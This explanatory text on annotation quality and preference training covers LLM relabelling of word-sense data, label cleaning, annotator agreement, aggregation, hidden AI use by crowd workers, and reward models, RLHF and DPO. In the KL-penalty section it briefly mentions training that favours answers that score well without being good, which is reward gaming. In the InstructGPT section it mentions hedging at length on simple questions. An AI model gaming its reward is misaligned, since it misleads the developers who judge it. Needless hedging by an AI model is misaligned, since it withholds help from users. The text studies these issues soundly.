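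The choice of items matters because the second answer can also be wrong. Suppose first and second answers are each wrong 30% of the time, and the second replaces the first. Re-asking about random items leaves the error rate at 30%, because it spoils as many correct labels as it fixes wrong ones. If half of the chosen items have wrong labels, re-asking cuts their error rate from 50% to 30%. This doesn't explain why random re-asking helped a little with the look-alike digits. Forhad and Shi treat repeated answers as independent, but a real person who misreads a 7 as a 1 may well do so again. A different annotator, or one with more information, would be safer for the second answer.

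### Relabelling a training set with AI models

The clearest evidence that correcting training labels can improve a model comes from word-sense disambiguation, the task of deciding which dictionary meaning a word has in a sentence. For about a decade, English systems had been stuck at around 79 to 83% on the standard test. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) suspected that the cause was SemCor, the collection of labelled text that most of these systems were trained on.

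OpenAI's GPT-5.5 relabelled all 226,036 labelled words in the dataset for $866, or about 0.4 cents each. For each word, it received the sentence, the five before it and the one after, along with every candidate meaning from the WordNet dictionary. Google's Gemma 4 31B separately relabelled the same words for $155. GPT-5.5's labels differed from the originals for 21.3% of words and Gemma's for 21.9%, most often for verbs in both cases.

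The researchers then retrained three systems from 2020 and 2021, BEM, ESCHER and ConSeC, changing only the training labels. The table shows accuracy in per cent on the original human test labels and on a version that a linguist corrected in 2022.

| System | Test labels | Trained on original labels | Trained on GPT-5.5 labels | Trained on Gemma labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEM | Original | 77.7 | 81.1 | 79.8 |
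| ESCHER | Original | 79.6 | 82.4 | 81.6 |
| ConSeC | Original | 81.6 | 84.1 | 84.1 |
| BEM | Corrected | 77.2 | 83.3 | 82.9 |
| ESCHER | Corrected | 79.3 | 84.8 | 83.5 |
| ConSeC | Corrected | 82.3 | 87.6 | 87.5 |

GPT-5.5's relabelling added 2.4 to 3.4 points on the original test labels, and Gemma's added 2.0 to 2.5. These are large gains for this task. In earlier published results, training ConSeC on about three times as much labelled data raised its score by only 1.2 points, from 82.0 to 83.2. The team also built a modern version of BEM, which scored about 3 points higher than the old one when trained on the original labels. Better labels therefore raised scores about as much as several years of progress in model design, and the two together added 6 points.

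The gains on the corrected test are about twice as large. Philippov and colleagues argue that a test with fewer errors in its answer key shows more of the improvement. That probably explains part of the difference, but the corrected test also leaves out words with only one meaning, on which no system could improve.

The retrained systems probably did not score higher merely by imitating GPT-5.5. The best evidence is that people wrote both sets of test labels before these AI models existed. If the new labels had only replaced SemCor's errors with GPT-5.5's own, training on them should have lowered agreement with the human test labels. Results were similar with Gemma, which comes from a different company, so the gains are also unlikely to depend on something peculiar to one model.

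The old labels had apparently led the AI models to choose each word's first-listed meaning too often. WordNet lists the most common meaning first, and the share of first meanings in the training labels fell from 73.7% to 68.1% after correction. The retrained models gained 12 to 18 points on test words with some other meaning and lost 0.5 to 3.3 points on the rest. These results count against the possibility that the models improved by choosing the first meaning more often, on a test whose labels also favour it.

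These checks are good evidence that the new labels were better overall. They do not show how many of GPT-5.5's roughly 48,000 changes were correct, because nobody reviewed a random sample of them.

Philippov and colleagues did use human reviewers to correct the test set. They had eight variants of GPT-5.5 answer the 4,917 questions in the linguist's version, and selected the 363 for which at least six variants gave an answer that differed from the label. Three professional lexicographers then chose a meaning for each word without seeing the old label or one another's answers. Where at least two agreed on a meaning, it became the label. This changed 211 labels and confirmed 96. The team removed the other 56 questions, 27 because at least two lexicographers found no answer that fitted and 29 because all three chose different meanings.

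One corrected label was for "study" in "The study focuses on a microbe found on Earth". The old label gave its meaning as the activity of studying, but all three lexicographers chose the written report. With the new test labels, GPT-5.5's score rose from 91.8% to 95.6%, while ConSeC's rose from 84.2% to 84.9%.

The selection favours AI models like GPT-5.5, because a label could change only where GPT-5.5 disputed it. The review screen also highlighted meanings that earlier annotators or the models had found plausible, which may have influenced the reviewers. But Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which came out after the selection, gained almost as much (3.3 points), so the corrections do not just reflect GPT-5.5's preferences. The 4,554 unreviewed questions probably contain few errors that AI models can spot, since at least four of five other model families agreed on an answer different from the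 label for only 1.1% of them.

### When cleaning brings no gain

Removing or flipping suspect labels did not improve a model that predicts which apps will disappear from Google's app store. *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction* (Dobles Montalvan, Mohsen and de Weerd, 2026) used 870,514 apps, labelled "stable" if they were still in the store at a second visit and "removed" if they were not. Some of these labels are wrong for predicting which apps Google will take down for breaking its rules, because developers also withdraw apps themselves and some spam apps have not been caught yet.

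The team used three error detectors. One flags apps with unusual features, another flags apps whose label differs from that of most similar apps, and the third flags apps whose label contradicts a simple model's prediction. They dropped the flagged apps from the training set, retrained the main model and measured its AUC on an unchanged test set. AUC is the chance that the model rates a random app that disappeared as more likely to disappear than a random stable one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

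| Apps removed from training | Number removed | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.791 |
| Flagged by all three detectors | 5,288 | 0.790 |
| Unusual features | 30,430 | 0.788 |
| Label differs from similar apps | 162,690 | 0.785 |
| Label contradicts a simple model | 185,451 | 0.768 |
| Flagged by at least one detector | 275,254 | 0.769 |

Flipping the labels that all three detectors flagged didn't help either. Across three detector settings, the change in AUC ranged from a gain of 0.0001 to a loss of 0.0055. The study includes no significance tests, so the smallest differences may be due to chance.

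Dobles Montalvan and colleagues offer three explanations. The first is that too few labels changed. This fits the apps that all three detectors flagged, which make up 0.9% of the training set. Even if all those labels were wrong, correcting them could hardly affect the overall score. But too few changes can't explain why removing much larger groups made the model worse.

For those groups, the researchers suggest that cleaning also removed hard but correctly labelled cases. Their other results support this. The model scored 0.794 when each of its parts trained on a balanced sample of only 100,000 apps, so having fewer examples does little harm in itself, and it evidently matters which ones are missing. Healthy-looking apps that Google took down contradict the usual pattern, and without them the model's predictions from that pattern become overconfident.

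The third explanation is that the test labels contain the same errors, which hide any improvement. Random errors alone could not hide it completely. If a share e of test labels is flipped at random, Cannings and colleagues' formulas give a measured error rate of e + (1 − 2e) times the true one. With 20% flips, a true gain of 5 points would shrink to 3. Errors that follow a pattern can hide a gain completely, as they can in RVL-CDIP. The errors in the app data probably follow a pattern, since the "stable" apps that the detectors flagged tend to look like abandoned spam. The researchers propose checking a sample of test apps by hand to settle the question.

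It isn't certain that the flagged labels are wrong. A model trained only on apps that all three detectors had flagged scored an AUC of 0.25, far worse than guessing. This doesn't show that the labels are wrong, because two of the detectors pick apps whose labels contradict the general pattern, and a model trained on such apps would learn the reverse of that pattern even if every label were correct. Better evidence comes from outside the dataset. Among removals that two malware scanners independently supported, flagged apps were only 0.43 times as common as expected, which fits the idea that developers had withdrawn many of the flagged apps.

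The two studies differ most in where the new labels came from. GPT-5.5 reread the sentences, and it had learned far more about English than the systems later trained on its labels. The app detectors used the same descriptions, ratings and download counts as the prediction model, so flipping a label added no new information about why an app had disappeared. The team would need takedown notices or answers from the developers to find that out.

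## Instructing annotators and measuring their agreement

A team collecting new labels or comparisons writes annotation guidelines, tests them on a small sample, and checks the annotators' work as it arrives. Annotators will still disagree on some items. They may be careless, read the instructions differently, or hold different values. The team has to find out which before it can decide how to respond.

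### Writing and testing guidelines

*Guidelines for the Creation of an Annotated Corpus* (Boudoua, Guiffant and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure. The team drafts short definitions of the categories and includes an "I don't know" option, so nobody has to force an unclear item into a category. At least two experts then label the same 40 to 50 items without seeing each other's answers. They measure their agreement, discuss the disagreements, revise the guidelines and do another round. In the researchers' experience, two rounds are usually enough.

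A checklist can catch some faults in the guidelines before the pilot. An analysis of guidelines from language research, cited in *Thomson* (2026), found that 77% had at least one flaw, such as an ambiguous definition, an unclear rating scale or no rule for edge cases. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2023) recommends filling the pilot with difficult cases, because a rule that changes late can force the team to relabel earlier work. Experts can do the first pilot, but the people who will do the real labelling should also try the guidelines, because experts tend to fill gaps in the instructions with knowledge that other annotators lack.

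Suppose the instruction for comparing two chatbot answers is "Choose the more helpful answer." A user has asked how to get a deposit back from a landlord. Answer A explains the law at length but gives the wrong deadline for a claim. Answer B is short and correct, and suggests sending a letter. One annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and picks A. Another takes it to mean useful in practice and picks B. After discussing the case, the team might write this instead:

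> Choose the answer that would better help this user do what they asked about. If only one answer has a factual error that could change what the user does, choose the other. If neither has such an error, prefer the one with clearer next steps. Do not reward extra length. If you cannot check an important fact, choose "can't judge".

The team can add the deposit case as a worked example, with the right choice and the reason for it. The new wording also specifies that accuracy matters more than detail, which the old wording left each annotator to decide.

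Agreement often rises as guidelines improve. Pastor and Oostdijk (2026), in *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse*, had three students look for tweets that leave a premise or conclusion unstated. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Alpha was 0.018 on the first 36 tweets. The team then required annotators to write out the premises and conclusion of each argument, and later specified which political topics counted. By the third set, alpha was 0.454.

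Agreement fell to 0.310 in the fourth set. A review found that one annotator had produced streaks of poor work, especially towards the end of a set. Since each set had only about 40 tweets and the annotators were gaining practice, better guidelines may explain only part of the earlier rise. *Annotating Errors in English Learners' Written Language Production* (2025) gives slightly more specific evidence about the effect of guidelines. Its two annotators agreed more on every measure over three batches. Their agreement on which passages to highlight improved most, after a major rewrite of that part of the guidelines.

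Preparing instructions for annotators can take months. *The Shape of Power* (2026), a dataset about power relations in dialogue, spent seven months on its categories, guidelines and pilots. After the first pilot, it shortened the guidelines and added worked examples.

### Choosing and checking annotators

Crowd workers, recruited online for small tasks, are an efficient choice if the task needs no special knowledge and the instructions fit on a screen. Trained contractors suit longer guidelines and finer distinctions because they have annotation experience and can learn a project's rules. Domain experts are necessary when the answer depends on professional knowledge, as with a diagnosis or a legal argument, but they are expensive and have little time. Klie and colleagues point out that experts need training too, because they know their field but not the project.

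A short paid test with known answers shows whether a candidate can apply the guidelines. Klie and colleagues cite research that found no clear relation between quality and the approval rate of an annotator's past work on a platform, but many teams hire anyone with a high rate instead of giving a test.

The team mixes items from a gold set into the main work. Annotators who miss too many can receive more training, redo a batch or leave the project. But if several annotators miss the same gold item, the guidelines or the gold label may be at fault. *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (2026) recommends rewriting the guidelines rather than retraining when a new annotator's agreement with the gold labels is too low. Most of Pastor and Oostdijk's annotators found more than two hours of annotation a day excruciating and reported that their work got much worse after that.

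Disputed items go to a senior reviewer, who should answer before seeing the other labels. In Pastor and Oostdijk's project, two validators saw the existing answers first. They agreed with the annotators more often than the annotators had agreed with one another, partly because they were choosing among those answers. The researchers therefore don't treat the validators' choices as evidence that the majority was right.

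Much of this advice comes from experience. Klie and colleagues examined 591 papers that introduced text datasets, 314 of which reported human annotation or checking. Few mentioned pilots or training, and the researchers rated quality management as subpar in 30%. They note that few studies have thoroughly measured how much these practices improve the labels.

### Cohen's kappa

Two annotators who choose at random will still agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Suppose they each judge the same 100 pairs of answers:

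| | Second annotator chooses A | Second annotator chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| First annotator chooses A | 45 | 15 |
| First annotator chooses B | 10 | 30 |

They agree on 75 pairs, so the observed agreement is 0.75. The first annotator chooses A 60% of the time and the second 55%. If their choices were unrelated, both would choose A in 0.60 × 0.55 = 33% of cases and both would choose B in 0.40 × 0.45 = 18%. The chance agreement is therefore 0.51, and

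κ = (0.75 − 0.51)/(1 − 0.51) = 0.24/0.49 ≈ 0.49.

A kappa of 0.49 means the annotators achieved about half of the possible agreement beyond chance. Boudoua and colleagues call 0.6 acceptable but recommend at least 0.8. These thresholds are conventions, and a small sample gives only a rough estimate of kappa. With 100 items, the 95% interval here runs from about 0.32 to 0.66. With a pilot of 50 items, it would run from about 0.24 to 0.73, so a rise from 0.49 to 0.60 after a revision could easily be due to chance.

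Correcting for chance agreement matters most when one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose two annotators both call 90 of 100 answers harmless and 2 harmful, and disagree on the other 8, with each calling 4 of them harmful. They agree 92% of the time, but kappa is only 0.29, because two people who each say "harmless" 94% of the time would agree on 89% of items by chance. They agree on only 2 of the 10 answers that at least one of them called harmful.

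Annotators can agree and still be wrong, for example if they all mistake memos for letters. Low agreement can mean that the categories are too fine. The three lexicographers who reviewed disputed word meanings for Philippov and colleagues reached a Fleiss's kappa (a version of kappa for more than two annotators) of only 0.537. The researchers tried four ways of merging closely related meanings, and each raised both the experts' agreement and the models' accuracy. If a project doesn't need the finer distinctions, merging categories may do more good than training the annotators further.

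### Combining several answers

The simplest way to combine answers is a majority vote. In the earlier budget example, three annotators work independently and are each right 80% of the time. All three are right with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384. The majority is therefore right 89.6% of the time, at three times the cost of a single label. A majority of five annotators is right 94.2% of the time. If the team asks a third person only when the first two disagree, it gets the same result as asking all three, with an average of 2.32 judgements per item.

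These gains depend on annotators making independent mistakes. If all three are wrong about the same 20% of items, the majority is also right 80% of the time, and paying for the extra annotators doesn't improve accuracy. If they are all wrong about the same 10% of items but make independent mistakes on the rest, and each is right 80% of the time overall, the majority is right about 87% of the time. Adding more annotators cannot raise that above 90%.

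A majority vote also counts a careful annotator no more than a careless one. In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a method that weights annotators by their estimated error rates, without needing to know the right answers in advance. *DAiSEE* (2016), a collection of labelled video clips, sets it out as a loop:

1. Estimate the right answer for each item from all the annotators' answers, for instance by majority vote.
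2. Use these estimates to work out how often each annotator makes each kind of mistake.
3. Estimate the right answers again, giving more weight to annotators who make fewer mistakes.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results settle.

Suppose the loop has estimated that one annotator is right 95% of the time and two others 60%, and that A and B are equally common. The best annotator chooses A for some item, and the other two choose B. If A is right, the probability of these three answers is 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.152. If B is right, it is 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.018. The probability that A is right is therefore 0.152/(0.152 + 0.018), or 89%, even though two of the three annotators chose B.

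The method also keeps a separate error rate for each true label. If an annotator labels 95% of harmful answers as harmful, but also half of the harmless ones, their "harmful" label is weak evidence and their "harmless" label is strong evidence. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) reports that the method does better than majority voting when annotators have different patterns of error. It also describes an extension called GLAD, which also estimates how easy each item is. In GLAD, an annotator of ability α labels an item of easiness β correctly with probability 1/(1 + e^(−αβ)). An annotator with an ability of 2 is right 88% of the time on an item with an easiness of 1, but only 55% of the time if the easiness is 0.1.

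Dawid and Skene's method estimates annotators' reliability from how well they agree with their peers, which *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023) compares to a popularity contest. If most annotators share a mistake, the method rates them as more reliable and gives less weight to anyone who avoids the mistake. Gold items, whose answers are already known, help with this problem. For *VGGSounder* (2025), a set of labelled videos, researchers fixed the answers for the gold items and used each annotator's errors on them as the method's starting point. The method also needs plenty of data when there are many categories. With 16 categories, it has to estimate a 16-by-16 table of error rates for each annotator. Klie and colleagues found only three datasets whose creators reported using a probabilistic method of this kind.

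Gold items aren't available when ordinary users compare two answers to their own questions. In *Users as Annotators*, Cai and Li (2025) propose taking the two answers from different models, one known to be better. A user who clicks at random will choose the better model 50% of the time. If attentive users choose it 70% of the time, a user who pays attention half the time will choose it 60% of the time. An algorithm estimates each user's attentiveness from how often they choose the better model, and drops the choices of careless users. It needs many choices per user, because someone who clicks at random has a 17% chance of picking the better model in at least seven out of ten comparisons. It would also classify a thoughtful user who prefers the weaker model as careless.

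### Telling the causes of disagreement apart

Repeated questions and short explanations from the annotators help to separate the causes.

| Cause | Typical signs | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | Missed gold items and streaks of errors | Shorter sessions, more training or a different annotator |
| Vague instructions | Each annotator is consistent, but they explain the rule differently | Revise the guidelines and relabel |
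| No settled opinion | Correct answers on gold items, but different answers to the same question on different days | Ask something more specific, allow "can't judge", or drop the item |
| Different values | Consistent annotators who understand the rule alike but still differ | Keep the separate answers, or decide whose judgement applies |

Agreement statistics alone rarely show whether guidelines are clear. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) describes a project that revised its guidelines after a pilot of about 50 items and then had five people label each item. All five gave different labels for only about 1% of items, and the researchers take this as a sign that the remaining disagreement didn't come from unclear guidelines. But a rule with two possible readings would split five people three to two, not five ways. Asking the annotators how they had understood the guidelines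 would be more convincing.

Pastor and Oostdijk could check this because their annotators wrote out their reasoning. One tweet mocked a leader for offering people a "choice" about Covid vaccines. One annotator found the unstated conclusion that there was no real choice, reasoning that a choice needs two workable options. The other two found nothing unstated. All three had followed the guidelines but differed in what they thought any reader would take for granted. In the final dataset, agreement (alpha) ranged from 0.218 to 0.753 between batches under the same guidelines, depending mostly on which three people had labelled them.

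### Ratings without a settled preference

RLHF assumes that annotators have preferences and that their answers reveal them. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that this is often untrue, particularly for questions about values. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions even when they have no opinion. People also make up preferences on the spot, and their answers then depend on the wording or whatever comes to mind.

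Ghafouri and colleagues looked for such answers in two existing datasets. In PRISM, where people rate chatbot answers, they found 44 cases in which someone rated the same exchange twice, with scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One annotator rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers judged that in 25 of the 44 cases the person had no real preference, and that in 14 they had made one up on the spot. These shares apply only to the contradictory ratings and depend on the researchers' reading of each case.

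PluriHarms asks 100 annotators to rate how harmful requests to a chatbot are. Three pairs of requests ask for the same thing in different words. When the same person rated both versions, the two scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. This rate ranged from 5% for one pair to 24% for a pair about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls. One annotator rated that request 100 in one wording and 0 in the other.

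Ghafouri and colleagues measured how consistently each annotator rated requests within a theme, such as self-harm or privacy, by comparing the spread of those ratings with the spread in random sets of the same person's ratings. The more consistent half of the annotators rated requests 13.2 points more harmful on average. Filtering out the inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict, harmful or harmless, for 18.6% of requests.

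This doesn't mean that 18.6% of the verdicts were wrong. In a simulation with five annotators per request, using only the consistent half flipped 17 verdicts, but using only the inconsistent half also flipped 11, so some of the change may come simply from having different people vote. The consistency measure also compares ratings of different requests, which makes somebody who rates everything about self-harm at 95 look more consistent than somebody who distinguishes a request for safety advice from a request for methods. This could also explain part of the 13-point gap.

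The repeated and reworded questions are better evidence that many ratings are unstable. Ghafouri and colleagues found that age, politics and other traits hardly predict which annotators will be inconsistent, so a team can't solve the problem by recruiting different people. They leave open whether filtering or down-weighting inconsistent annotators would produce a better reward model.

A team can check how consistent its annotators are by repeating 5 to 8% of each person's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat. The researchers recommend 15 to 20 repeats per person. In their example, repeating 5% of 10,000 judgements adds $250 to a budget of $5,000. Repeats won't reveal vague instructions, because someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will give the same answer twice.

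### Keeping disagreement in the data

Majority voting gives a three-to-two split the same label as a unanimous vote. Developers can instead use a soft label, like the half-horse, half-cow one for picture D, but with the annotators' votes setting the proportions. If three of five annotators call an answer harmful, the training target is 60% harmful and 40% harmless, and the penalty is lowest when the model gives "harmful" a probability of 0.6. The model can then learn which cases people dispute, and a developer can treat those differently from clear ones.

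Pastor and Oostdijk compared the two approaches on their tweets by training one model on majority labels and another on soft labels, the probabilities from Dawid and Skene's method. On the test set, the soft-label model found 70.6% of the unstated arguments and the majority-label model found 60.8%, a difference of about five tweets. Accuracy was 68.9% with soft labels and 66.9% with majority labels. In cross-validation on the other 1,333 tweets, accuracy was again higher with soft labels (71.8% against 69.4%), but the share of unstated arguments found was lower (64.8% against 67.1%). The two models also used different penalty formulas, so even the gain in accuracy may not come from the soft labels. Pastor and Oostdijk describe the results as preliminary.

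Soft labels are useful only if the disagreement reflects real differences in judgment. If two of the five annotators were clicking at random, a 60/40 label just preserves their noise. Many uses also need a single answer, such as whether a chatbot should refuse a request. When annotators differ over values, hiring more of them measures the split more precisely, but somebody still has to decide which view the model should follow. A dataset can provide both soft labels and single answers if its creators publish the individual answers along with the combined label, as Philippov and colleagues did with their corrected word meanings.

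### Annotators who secretly use AI

When an annotator pastes the task into a chatbot, the project pays human rates for an AI label. This also undermines majority voting, because annotators who use the same chatbot will tend to make the same mistakes. Gold items offer little protection, because a chatbot may well get them right.

Undisclosed AI use varies widely between platforms. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same five-minute survey about drones and privacy on Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk in July and August 2025. They suspected AI use by 8% of 50 participants on Prolific and 83.7% of 49 on Mechanical Turk. All participants had approval rates above 98%. The researchers flagged people who copied survey text and pasted in text from elsewhere, who pasted at least once per open question, or who admitted to using AI. They couldn't confirm individual cases,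 and their counts included people who used AI only to polish their own writing.

Countermeasures had mixed results. When Xu and Malkin asked another 50 people on Prolific not to use AI, they detected no AI use, although with numbers this small the drop from four people to none could be chance. When they disabled copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, careless answers partly replaced AI ones. Suspected AI use fell to at least 27.5%, but 29.4% of participants now gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question.

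Researchers often look for the wrong signs that crowd workers have used AI. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected written answers from crowd workers. Of these 100, 44 had noticed AI-written answers, and 28 of the 44 took unusually fast completion as a sign. But in Xu and Malkin's study, suspected AI users were if anything slower, with a median of about ten minutes compared with six for the others. A multiple-choice question about the survey text worked better. While 91% of the others got it right, 67% of suspected AI users did, perhaps because they used AI for the written answers and clicked carelessly through everything else.

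These figures come from surveys with written answers. Annotators record a comparison with a single click, so one who follows a chatbot's advice may leave no pasted text to detect. Occasionally asking for a short written reason would give the team some text to examine.

Even when annotators are openly allowed to use AI, it can still influence their labels. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), 410 crowd workers labelled texts on subjective questions, some with suggestions from an AI model. Those who saw suggestions were no faster, but they felt more confident and their labels moved towards the model's. When the researchers used these labels to test the model, its scores rose sharply, by up to 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1 for some labels. On objective questions, however, *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that people judged better with AI assistance than without it.

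## Training a model on human comparisons

To train a chatbot on thousands of comparisons, developers need a formula that links choices to scores and a way to make the chatbot write higher-scoring answers.

### From choices to scores

Take the two answers about the landlord's deposit: A is long and gives a wrong deadline, and B is short and correct. Suppose a reward model scores A at 0.5 and B at 2.0. The Bradley-Terry formula, published in 1952, turns these scores into the probability that an annotator prefers B:

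P(B over A) = e^2.0/(e^2.0 + e^0.5) = 1/(1 + e^(−1.5)) ≈ 0.82

Only the gap between the scores matters, so scores of 100.5 and 102.0 would give the same result. A gap of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

The reward model's penalty, or loss, is again a negative logarithm, this time of the probability it gave to the annotator's choice. If the annotator chose B, the loss is −ln 0.82, or 0.20, and training widens the gap slightly. If the annotator chose A, the loss is −ln 0.18, or 1.70, and training narrows the gap more than four times as strongly. If 82% of annotators prefer B, the average loss is lowest when the gap is 1.5. A reward model can therefore learn what share of annotators prefer each response, even though each annotator only picks a winner. Most pairs get a single vote, so the model has to learn this from similar pairs.

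Developers usually build the reward model from the fine-tuned language model. They replace the last layer, which predicts the next token, with one that outputs a single number.

### Reinforcement learning against the scores

When the language model then trains on its own new answers, the aim is not simply to maximise the reward model's score. Training maximises

r(y) − β ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)),

where r(y) is the score of answer y, π(y) is the probability that the current model writes it, and π_ref(y) is the probability that the model wrote it before this stage began. The second term is a penalty for drifting away from that earlier model, called the reference model, and β sets its strength.

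Suppose β is 0.1. An answer that scores 2.0 and has become 20 times as likely as before has a score of 2.0 − 0.1 × ln 20 = 1.70 after the penalty. An answer that scores 2.5 but has become 20,000 times as likely ends up with only 1.51. The penalty preserves some variety in the answers. It also keeps the model's output close to the kind of text that the reward model scores accurately. If the output moves too far from that text, training can favour answers that score well without being good.

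### InstructGPT

OpenAI's InstructGPT made this procedure well known in 2022. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors who had done well on a screening test that partly measured their ability to spot harmful output. Most prompts came from customers who were trying out earlier versions of the model. The contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, which yields 6 to 36 comparisons. When the team shuffled the comparisons from all prompts into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, because each answer appeared in several comparisons. The team solved this by processing all the comparisons for a prompt together, which also saved computing time.

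The annotators agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons. If each annotator independently matched a common standard equally often on every pair, that agreement rate would mean each matched it about 84% of the time. In practice, disagreement is probably concentrated on close pairs, but a reward model clearly learns from many choices that another careful annotator would have made differently. OpenAI's reward models predicted the choices of the annotators whose comparisons they were trained on 72.4% of the time, and those of other annotators 69.6% of the time.

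Annotators preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3, which has the same 175 billion parameters, in 85% of cases. They still preferred it in 71% of cases when GPT-3's prompt included examples of good behaviour. They also preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to the full-sized GPT-3. On tasks such as summarising a given text, InstructGPT models made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

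These comparisons combine the effects of training on written answers and of reinforcement learning. To separate them, the team also compared InstructGPT with a model of the same size trained only on the written answers, and annotators preferred InstructGPT 73% of the time. Annotators who had supplied no training data had similar preferences, so the model had not just learned the tastes of the people who supplied its training data.

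After this training, InstructGPT still accepted false premises, hedged at length on simple questions and sometimes ignored instructions. It showed no significant improvement on two tests of social bias. It also got worse at some standard language tasks, though the team largely corrected this by mixing ordinary next-token prediction into the last stage. Annotators prioritised helpfulness during training, but the team asked them to prioritise truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation.

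### Direct preference optimisation

Reinforcement learning is complicated and can be unstable. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to train the language model on the comparisons directly. Their method, DPO, starts from a known result. For any reward r, the model that best balances reward against drift writes answer y with probability

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β)/Z,

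where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the reference model writes only A and B, each half the time, and β is 0.5. With scores of 0.5 and 2.0, the best model writes B with probability e^4/(e^4 + e^1), or 95%.

Z is a sum over every possible answer, so nobody can calculate it for a real model. But the equation can also be solved for the reward:

r(y) = β ln(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β ln Z

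The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the gap between two rewards, and Z is the same for both answers to a prompt, so Z cancels. In the example, the gap is 0.5 × [ln(0.953/0.5) − ln(0.047/0.5)] = 1.5, the same as the gap between the original scores. The language model's own probabilities can therefore replace a reward model's scores.

DPO puts this gap into the reward model's loss. At the start, the model is identical to the reference model, so the gap is 0 and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69, for every pair. Each update makes the winning answer more likely relative to the losing one, and the updates are largest for pairs that the model ranks wrongly. In tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or outperformed reinforcement learning at controlling sentiment, summarising and holding a dialogue. The drawback of basic DPO is that the model learns only from the answers in the dataset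 and never gets a score for new answers it writes.

### Strong preferences and ties

Developers who record how strong each preference is can require a larger score gap for stronger preferences. With a required margin of 1, the gap of 1.5 between B and A counts as only 0.5, so the loss rises from 0.20 to 0.47. Training then pushes the scores further apart.

Lambert's *Preference Data* gives an example of a five-point scale from "A is much better" through "tie" to "B is much better". A scale with an even number of points forces the labeller to choose one answer. A tie can still be useful for training if it counts as half a win for each answer, because the loss is then lowest when the two scores are equal. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) adapts DPO to data with ties, and *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trains reward models on graded ratings.

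Annotators use rating scales differently, so *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) proposes asking them which of two preferences is stronger. An annotator might decide that B beats A by more than D beats C. The gap between D and C then becomes the minimum for the gap between B and A.

In the main test, one version of the method ranked held-out pairs about 8 percentage points more accurately than the best alternative. Another version, which gave strong preferences more weight, ranked the pairs less accurately but trained a model that wrote better answers. Ranking more close pairs correctly can evidently mean ranking fewer clear ones correctly. AI models made all the judgements about how strong each preference was, so the study does not show how reliably people could make them.

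### Answers from the model being trained

A comparison is most useful if the model could have written both answers itself. For example, if a chatbot begins every reply with a long apology, comparisons between two answers from another chatbot that never apologises cannot correct this habit. Researchers call data generated by the current model "on-policy", though Lambert notes that for comparisons the term usually includes data from closely related models, such as the model's previous version.

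*CroCo* (2026) tested the difference by training EuroLLM-9B, a multilingual model, with DPO. When the model trained on pairs of its own answers, it improved on the baseline in 10 of 14 settings. When it trained on pairs from a smaller model, aya-3B, the gains were at most 1.7 points, and many results were flat or slightly negative. aya-3B improved in 11 of 14 settings when it trained on its own answers, which suggests that the quality of those answers doesn't explain EuroLLM-9B's weaker results.

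*P²-DPO* (2026) argues mathematically that DPO cannot teach an answer the reference model would never produce, because DPO keeps the trained model close to the reference model. Strictly, this applies only to answers with zero probability, which language models rarely assign. But an extremely unlikely answer still has to become far more likely before the model writes it.

Rafailov and colleagues therefore recommend drawing both answers from the reference model. If the only available dataset came from an unknown model, they suggest first fine-tuning on the winning answers, so that the reference model writes more like the dataset. As training continues, however, the model drifts away from even its own earlier answers. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) warns that fixed data can also reinforce bad habits of the model that wrote it.

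The remedy is to collect comparisons in rounds. Meta, for example, collected them in 14 batches for its Llama 2 models. People cannot compare answers fast enough for every training step, so online DPO uses a reward model to do it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes how the current model writes several answers to each prompt, the reward model scores them, and the best and worst become a new pair for DPO. This makes DPO less simple, because the team has to train a reward model, which standard DPO does not need.

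### Better checking in Skywork-Reward-V2

*Skywork-Reward-V2*, a 2025 project that cleaned up public comparison data, provides the most detailed evidence on whether careful human judgement improves a reward model. In one experiment, the same annotators checked three sets of comparisons, each in a different way. The researchers then trained a reward model on each set, starting from the same model each time, and averaged each reward model's scores over several benchmarks.

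| What annotators had | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| No new data (starting model) | 71.0 | |
| The conversation and the two answers | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| Task-specific guidance as well | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| The full protocol, with search and AI tools | 74.2 | 3.2 |

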